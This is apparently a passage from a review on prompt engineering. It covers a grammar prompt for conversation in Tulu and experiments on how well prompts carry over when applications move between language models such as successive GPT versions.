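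Whether a grammar section is worth writing may depend on what else the prompt contains. The grammar added about 40 points on each of the three models when the prompt had no other material about the language. It added much less on one of them when the prompt already had good examples and a word list.

### A deliberately wrong grammar

Models might ignore the tables and rely on traces of Tulu from their training. To test this, Devadiga and Chopra falsified the grammar and ran Gemini again. They swapped the endings that mark direct and indirect objects, reversed gender agreement, and changed the verb forms.

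| Measure | Correct grammar | Wrong grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical accuracy | 85% | 38% |
| Kannada contamination | 5% | 32% |
| Correct vocabulary | 92% | 71% |
| Fluency (out of 5) | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Gemini scored about 60% with no grammar and more than 20 points lower with the false one. This is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the grammar it receives. It also means that a linguist's mistake in the tables would harm the model's output in the same way.

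The size of the drop is harder to interpret. If the ten examples kept their correct endings, they contradicted the false rules, and contradictions in a prompt can lower a model's performance on any subject. That might explain why vocabulary also suffered, although the false rules covered only endings and agreement. Contamination rose sixfold even though the list of forbidden words had not changed. The researchers point out that it stayed below 35% and conclude that models prioritise the bans over the rules. But the increase suggests that Gemini follows the bans less reliably when the rest of the prompt doesn't make sense.

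### Why grammar helped here and not in Kalamang

Aycock and colleagues found that a grammar's explanations added almost nothing beyond its example sentences in Kalamang translation, whereas a short grammar more than tripled accuracy in Tulu conversation. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways that all favour grammar in the Tulu case.

A translator has to express a particular meaning, and rules about word order won't help if the Kalamang word for "kidney" is missing. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini a list of Kalamang's grammatical features but no Kalamang words, it scored 10.8 for translation into Kalamang, against 11.0 with no material at all. In conversation, a model can choose what to say, and it can answer a greeting or a question about the family using the words in its prompt. The Tulu researchers' example questions covered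 such everyday subjects.

Besides endings, the first version of the Tulu grammar listed pronouns, two complete verbs and 30 common words, so it probably helped partly as a small dictionary, as with the explanations in the Kalamang book. The wrong-grammar test shows that the endings mattered too, but not how much of the 40-point gain came from them.

Instead of 80,000 words of prose, the Tulu prompt states in 800 tokens which ending goes with which person or case, and the model can copy the right form from a table. Devadiga and Chopra report that complete tables beat partial examples by 8 to 12 points. A description in ordinary language scored 85%, compared with 62% for a formal notation of the kind used to define programming languages and 58% for fill-in templates. GPT-5 succeeded with tiny invented grammars and failed with large ones, which also suggests that a short, explicit set of rules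 is easier to apply.

However, length alone may not be the reason. Aycock and colleagues found no relation between prompt length and translation score, although they compared only three versions of the book.

Kannada probably also helped, despite being the source of the contamination. It has the same eight cases as Tulu, builds words from suffixes in the same way and also puts the verb last. A model that can already write Kannada therefore needs mainly the Tulu forms to put into that structure. Narayanan and Aepli raised their model's score for Tulu from 12.8 to 17.3 by training it to translate English into Kannada, a step that added no Tulu. Devadiga and Chopra say that their method may not work for languages without a well-resourced relative, and Kalamang is one of those.

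The scores also measure different things. The chrF++ score used for Kalamang depends mostly on vocabulary, whereas the Tulu checker tests for the forms that the prompt prescribes. Grammatical information did help slightly on the two tasks that were directly about Kalamang grammar.

Examples helped somewhat in Tulu too. With 20 example answers and no grammar, Gemini scored 58% for grammar and 32% for contamination. With the short grammar and its 30 words, it scored 65% and 28%. This difference is much smaller than the one between the full prompt and the short request, and on 100 questions it could be due to chance.

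Existing translations would allow a direct comparison. The volunteers who worked with Narayanan and Aepli had translated 1,300 English sentences into Tulu by the time of their experiments. Running the Tulu prompt on those sentences, with and without its grammar section, would repeat the Kalamang test on a language with a well-known relative. The reference translations would also come from people who did not help write the prompt.

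## Moving prompts from one model to another

One prompt made three different models write better Tulu. The OntoChatGPT team said their method would also work with Google's Bard, but they never tried it. Anyone who relies on a prompt is likely to face this question eventually, because AI companies retire old models and replace them with new ones that behave differently. The claim that a prompt "transfers" to a new model can mean any of the following:

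| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It runs | The new model returns output that people or software can use |
| It helps | The new model does better with the prompt than without it |
| It helps as much | The new model gains as much as the old one did, or as much as it would from a prompt tuned for it |
| It is good enough | The new model reaches the accuracy that the job requires |

A prompt can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a job requires 90% accuracy, and a prompt raises one model from 50% to 91%. On a second model, it raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, so it helps, but less than before and not enough for the job. A third model scores 95% without the prompt and 93% with it, which still meets the requirement even though the prompt makes the model slightly worse.

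### Tursio and three versions of GPT

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe what happened to their own product, Tursio, which lets employees question their company's databases in plain English. Tursio turns each question into operations such as filtering, grouping and sorting, and runs them on the data. An average question takes 33 calls to language models, so if each call failed independently 0.1% of the time, about 3% of questions would involve a failure.

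The engineers built Tursio in 2023 on GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 32,000 tokens. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut this model down a year later. The engineers moved Tursio to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down in three months, and they moved Tursio to GPT-4.1.

The company had a large set of regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

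| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewritten | 100% |

The old prompts still passed nearly every test on both newer models, but the few failures were enough to break the automated software release process. The engineers had developed the prompts on GPT-4-32k, so the perfect score there is unsurprising, and the drop on the newer models does not show that those models were worse at the task.

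Both newer models invented column names, left out filters and made mistakes about sorting and grouping. Each also had faults of its own:

- GPT-4.1 took questions literally. When a user asked about a trend "over time" or about the "last three months", it left out the sorting that the question implied, which GPT-4-32k had worked out for itself.
- GPT-4.5-preview often broke the output format. It added remarks, such as a note that it could not find something, that Tursio's software could not read. It also sorted results when the question did not call for it.

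The old prompt for finding filters was a few lines long and required underscores in column names, ruled out quotation marks, and gave some examples. The rewritten prompt specifies the exact output format and what to return if there are no filters, and it requires the model to infer columns that the question only implies. Across the product, prompts grew from a few lines to about a page.

The engineers used the failing tests to guide their repairs, so the 100% for the rewritten prompts shows that they fixed the faults they knew about. They do not report how the rewritten prompts did on GPT-4-32k or GPT-4.5-preview, so explicit rules might help all three models or suit only GPT-4.1.

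Tripathi and colleagues then built a separate test bed of 110 questions, based on hundreds of customers' workloads, to prepare for the next change of model. The hardest questions omit details or use everyday wording, such as "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months". When a new model arrives, the engineers run the test bed, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes, then run the regression tests. Their first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure has cut the time to a couple of weeks.

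They give no pass rates for the test bed. With only 110 questions, it could miss a drop as small as the one that broke Tursio's releases, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 97% (95% Wilson interval). It is more likely to catch such a drop than 110 ordinary questions would be, since it includes some that had failed when the model changed.

### OpenAI's changing advice

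OpenAI's guidance for GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues followed, called for more explicit prompts because that model infers less of what a prompt leaves out. A year later, in *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI gave almost the opposite advice. It recommended that developers tune their prompts for GPT-5.5 separately instead of swapping it in for an older model. They should start with the shortest prompt that does the job, test it on representative examples, and not carry over every old instruction.

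OpenAI's reason is that old prompts often spell out steps that earlier models needed but that can add noise or make answers mechanical on GPT-5.5. OpenAI also recommends using words such as ALWAYS and NEVER only for rules without exceptions. Tursio's page-long prompts and the Tulu prompt, with its capitals and prohibitions, might therefore both need trimming for GPT-5.5, though nobody has reported trying either.

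*GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, a post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reports that OpenAI recommends starting from scratch instead of trusting existing prompts. But OpenAI also publishes *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, instructions for a coding agent that updates existing projects, and there the preferred change for many projects is a new model name and a light rewrite of the prompt.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers sample prompts based on the behaviour of one model, GPT-6 Astra, and tells developers to evaluate them on their own model and workload, even if that model is another GPT-6. It does not repeat the earlier fresh-baseline recommendation. Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. It is also more sensitive to instructions in the files it can read, so OpenAI recommends checking those files for unclear or conflicting rules.

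OpenAI knows its models well, but these guides contain no measurements of how much worse an old prompt performs on a new model. Several controlled experiments have measured this.

### Tuned prompts on other models

A prompt optimiser automates the kind of rewriting Tursio's engineers did. It runs a prompt on training questions, often uses a language model to analyse the mistakes and propose new wording, and keeps the versions that score best. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, tuned prompts this way on DeepSeek-V3 for five difficult reasoning tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes and recommending films. They then ran the prompts unchanged on two other models.

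| Model | Original prompts | Prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Prompts tuned on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 85.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

The borrowed prompts helped both models, but much less than they had helped DeepSeek-V3. On GPT-4.1 they added 5.9 percentage points, while tuning on GPT-4.1 itself added 19.5. A developer who compared only the original and borrowed prompts would see an improvement but not know that tuning could add another 14 points. The advantage of tuning on the model itself is probably slightly overstated, because Shi and colleagues tested several finalists and reported the best result.

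The effect also varied between tasks. With the borrowed prompts, GPT-4.1's score rose from 75.0% to 92.1% on film recommendations but fell from 87.0% to 82.5% on a task about people's beliefs. On a task about shapes, it rose only from 43.0% to 52.0%, although GPT-4.1 reached 94.5% with its own tuned prompt.

In a larger experiment, borrowed prompts made results slightly worse on average. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tuned a separate prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The test had 400 items, and for each one the model had to judge whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Every model then ran the prompts tuned for the other ten, giving 110 combinations.

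Using a prompt from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with the plain prompt each model started from. The effect of moving a prompt from one model to another also did not predict the effect of moving one in the opposite direction. Since similarity is the same in both directions but prompt transfer is not, two models can be similar without being able to share prompts.

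Individual answers changed more than average accuracy did. With a borrowed prompt, a model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the items, so about 38 of its 400 answers changed, although the number of right answers fell by only about six. A company that had checked the old answers one by one would have to check the answers again.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) got more positive but still uneven results in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They gave eight models chess puzzles as text, with a list of the legal moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move in the solution. They started with a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move and used six optimisers to try to improve it on 559 training puzzles.

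Seven of the models ended up with a changed prompt. The researchers ran each of these prompts on the seven other models, using 559 test puzzles. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the starting prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same.

The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. Jev is a weak chess player that chooses a move from a list instead of writing text. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.5% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, 16.3% on average when the best optimiser tuned the prompt on DeepSeek itself, and 17.6% with Jev's prompt. Tuning helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the most, raising its score from 26.3% to 33.9%, but its prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

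The smallest of these gains, 0.18 points, amounts to a single puzzle, so it is weak evidence that all seven improved. The researchers also chose which prompts to transfer based on the prompts' scores on the test puzzles. This favours prompts that happen to suit those puzzles and may have inflated the gains on other models too.

None of the borrowed prompts made a weak model good at chess. DeepSeek still failed more than 80% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt. When three of the models played short games against a chess engine, the tuned prompts produced no statistically significant improvement in their moves.

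Lesort and colleagues cite earlier findings that tuned prompts transfer better from small models to larger ones than the other way round. In their own results, they saw this pattern in only a few cases.

### Short advice and shortened examples

The length and content of a prompt may affect how well it carries over. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tested short pieces of advice. They used four small models that can either answer directly or reason in writing first:

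1. Each model answers the same programming questions in both ways.
2. GPT-5.4-mini examines the questions on which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, and explains what made the difference.
3. GPT-5.4 condenses the explanations into general advice, which adds about 56 tokens to the prompt.
4. The model answers new questions with this advice and without written reasoning.

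For example, one prompt for predicting whether a program will crash included instructions to check the number and types of the inputs first and to report the earliest failure.

The researchers then gave each model the advice distilled from the other three. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the original prompt and how often the advice helped.

| Task | Model's own advice | Another model's advice | Tests where borrowed advice helped |
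|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors when code runs | +6.0 | +4.4 | 48 of 60 |
| Writing code | +3.6 | +2.7 | 34 of 48 |
| Predicting a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 |
| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 |
| All | +3.5 | +1.3 | 148 of 228 |

The borrowed advice kept about three-quarters of the gain on the first two tasks and none of it on the others. For predicting inputs and outputs, it helped slightly more often than not but lowered the average score, so the losses must have been larger on average than the gains. A developer who tried the advice on one new model might easily see a small improvement and wrongly expect the same on the next.

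Shortening a prompt can also make it less portable. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, studied a prompt that turns a student's request for a computer program into logical statements. The prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example. A program deleted parts of this example, ran the model again, and kept each deletion only if the output still matched. Across six models, this removed an average of 65% of the text.

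Each model then ran the examples shortened on the other five models, ten times each. The results below come from runs at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting.

| Model on which the example was shortened | Tokens left (approx.) | Other models that gave usable output | Average match with the full example's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 153 | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
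| Qwen-2.5-32B | 63 | 0 of 5 | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 4 of 5 | Below 50% |

The most heavily shortened examples worked worst on other models. At a temperature of 0.5, the program left Qwen-2.5-32B's example longer, at about 97 tokens, and this version worked on all five other models with an average match of 93.4%. One model may therefore need text that another does not. A developer who shortens a prompt to save money, or follows OpenAI's advice to start from the shortest one that works, may be fitting it more closely to a single model.

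Some models did better with an example shortened using another model than with one shortened using themselves. Qwen-2.5-72B matched its target 90.8% of the time with its own shortened example, but 100% of the time with those from Gemma, Mistral and the small Llama model. These results come from only two test cases with two requests each, so they are better evidence that shortened examples can fail to transfer between models than of which models produce the most transferable ones.

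The most favourable result comes from an optimiser for models that read images. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) used it to tune prompts on three such models, then tested them unchanged on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. The test used eight sets of questions, five of them about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. The transferred prompts averaged between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 70.3% for a prompt that a rival optimiser had tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B. A prompt tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B with the first optimiser scored highest, at 75.0%.

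### Why a prompt suits one model better than another

The most likely cause is that people and optimisers write prompts to correct one model's mistakes. When another model does not make those mistakes, the added instructions are unnecessary and may distract it, and its own mistakes remain uncorrected.

Chlenski and colleagues found that the change a new prompt caused in one model's confidence in each answer barely predicted the change in another's. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), the average was 0.09. The confidence levels of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were closely related across answers (0.84), but the changes a new prompt caused in them were almost unrelated (0.10).

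Models may also reach the same answer from different evidence. In a reading test with yes-or-no questions, researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the answer shifted. Two models' agreement was typically 0.72 for their answers but 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Agreement on answers was higher partly because both models knew the right answer, and the gap shrank when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer. An instruction that draws attention to a neglected sentence might therefore help one model but be redundant for another that already relied on that sentence.

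Faisal and colleagues found that advice borrowed from another model fixed 47% of the questions that only the receiving model had got wrong and 21% of those that both models had got wrong. This is weak evidence against the idea that borrowed advice works by correcting mistakes the models share, because questions that both models get wrong are probably harder. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each question once, so the receiving model might have got some of its unshared failures right on a second try without advice.

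Differences in how models format their output are easier to spot. GPT-4.5-preview's remarks broke Tursio's software even when the model had interpreted the question correctly. Tripathi and colleagues also report that examples marked up in XML, a format that puts labels around each piece of text, worked better than examples in JSON or plain text, though they give no figures. OntoChatGPT's prompts are all in JSON, so moving it to another model might mean changing their layout as well as their wording. OpenAI recommends removing descriptions of the output format from GPT-5.5 prompts and enforcing the format with a separate feature, Structured Outputs. This should prevent many failures like Tursio's, but it limits the system to vendors that offer such a feature.

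Jev could not make formatting errors because it only chose from a list. The optimiser therefore only had to correct its chess, which may explain why the resulting prompt helped so many other models.

Models also respond differently to worked examples. One of the chess optimisers leaves the instruction unchanged and adds puzzles that the model solved in training. This raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5. The best optimiser for Flash Lite produced prompts that were about 78% examples by length, which may be why Flash Lite's prompt made other models perform worse.

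Models also differ in what they already know. Retrieved medical passages helped the weakest of nine models and harmed the strongest. Better wording cannot make up for missing knowledge. Shi and colleagues' optimiser raised DeepSeek-V3's score on medical exam questions only from 84.8% to 86.5%. They found that some of the remaining errors were on questions that needed specialised knowledge neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the model writing the prompts had.

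### Do facts carry over better than wording?

The facts in a prompt may carry over to a new model better than the instructions around them. The insurance database marks agents with the code AG whichever model writes the query, and a model that has never seen the code has to guess it. An instruction such as "infer implicit columns" helps only a model that would otherwise fail to do so.

Some of the earlier cases support this. Ganz and Perigaud's three extra tables improved the SQL of both models they tested, and the German guideline on mouth cancer reduced false content in the answers of all five models that received it.

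A supplied fact can stop being useful even if it remains true. GPT-5.4 had probably learned most of what the retrieved medical passages contained, and it did worse with them. A public guideline may stop being useful as soon as a newer model has learned it, but facts that no model could have learned, such as a hospital's own antibiotic policy or a patient's test results, should stay useful much longer.

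The new model also has to be able to use the facts. The brain-scanning ontology helped a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters far more than it helped smaller ones, and the Pizza ontology, written in an unsuitable notation, made a large Llama model perform worse than it did with no ontology. The notation is part of the wording, so facts and wording are hard to separate in practice.

None of the transfer experiments tested the hypothesis directly. Their prompts consisted mainly of instructions and worked examples, and most of the tasks needed few outside facts. A direct test would involve tuning a prompt full of specialist facts on one model, moving only the facts, only the instructions, or both to a second model, and comparing the results with those of a prompt tuned on the second model. Until someone runs such a test, the hypothesis is a reasonable guide to what to keep when a model changes,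 but it doesn't justify skipping retesting.

### Other languages

The transfer experiments mostly used English and general tasks such as reading, reasoning, programming and chess. The experiments with Tursio and medical images came closest to specialised work, and none tested a low-resource language.

Prompts might transfer more easily, in one respect, between models that know almost nothing of a language. The prompt has to supply nearly everything, so different models may gain similar amounts from it. The results for the Tulu grammar fit this pattern, at least when the prompt contains nothing else about the language.

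Transfer might be harder in other respects. Devadiga and Chopra forbade certain Kannada words because they kept appearing in the models' Tulu answers. A newer model might make different mistakes that the list would not prevent, perhaps with words borrowed from Malayalam or Hindi. Their fixed spelling in Latin letters also suited the tokenisers of the models they tested, and another model might split the same words into more pieces.

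Retesting is also harder for Tulu. Tursio can run its regression tests overnight because software can compare each query with the expected one. The automatic grammar checker for Tulu checks answers only against the prompt's own rules, so native speakers would have to judge a new set of answers after each change of model.
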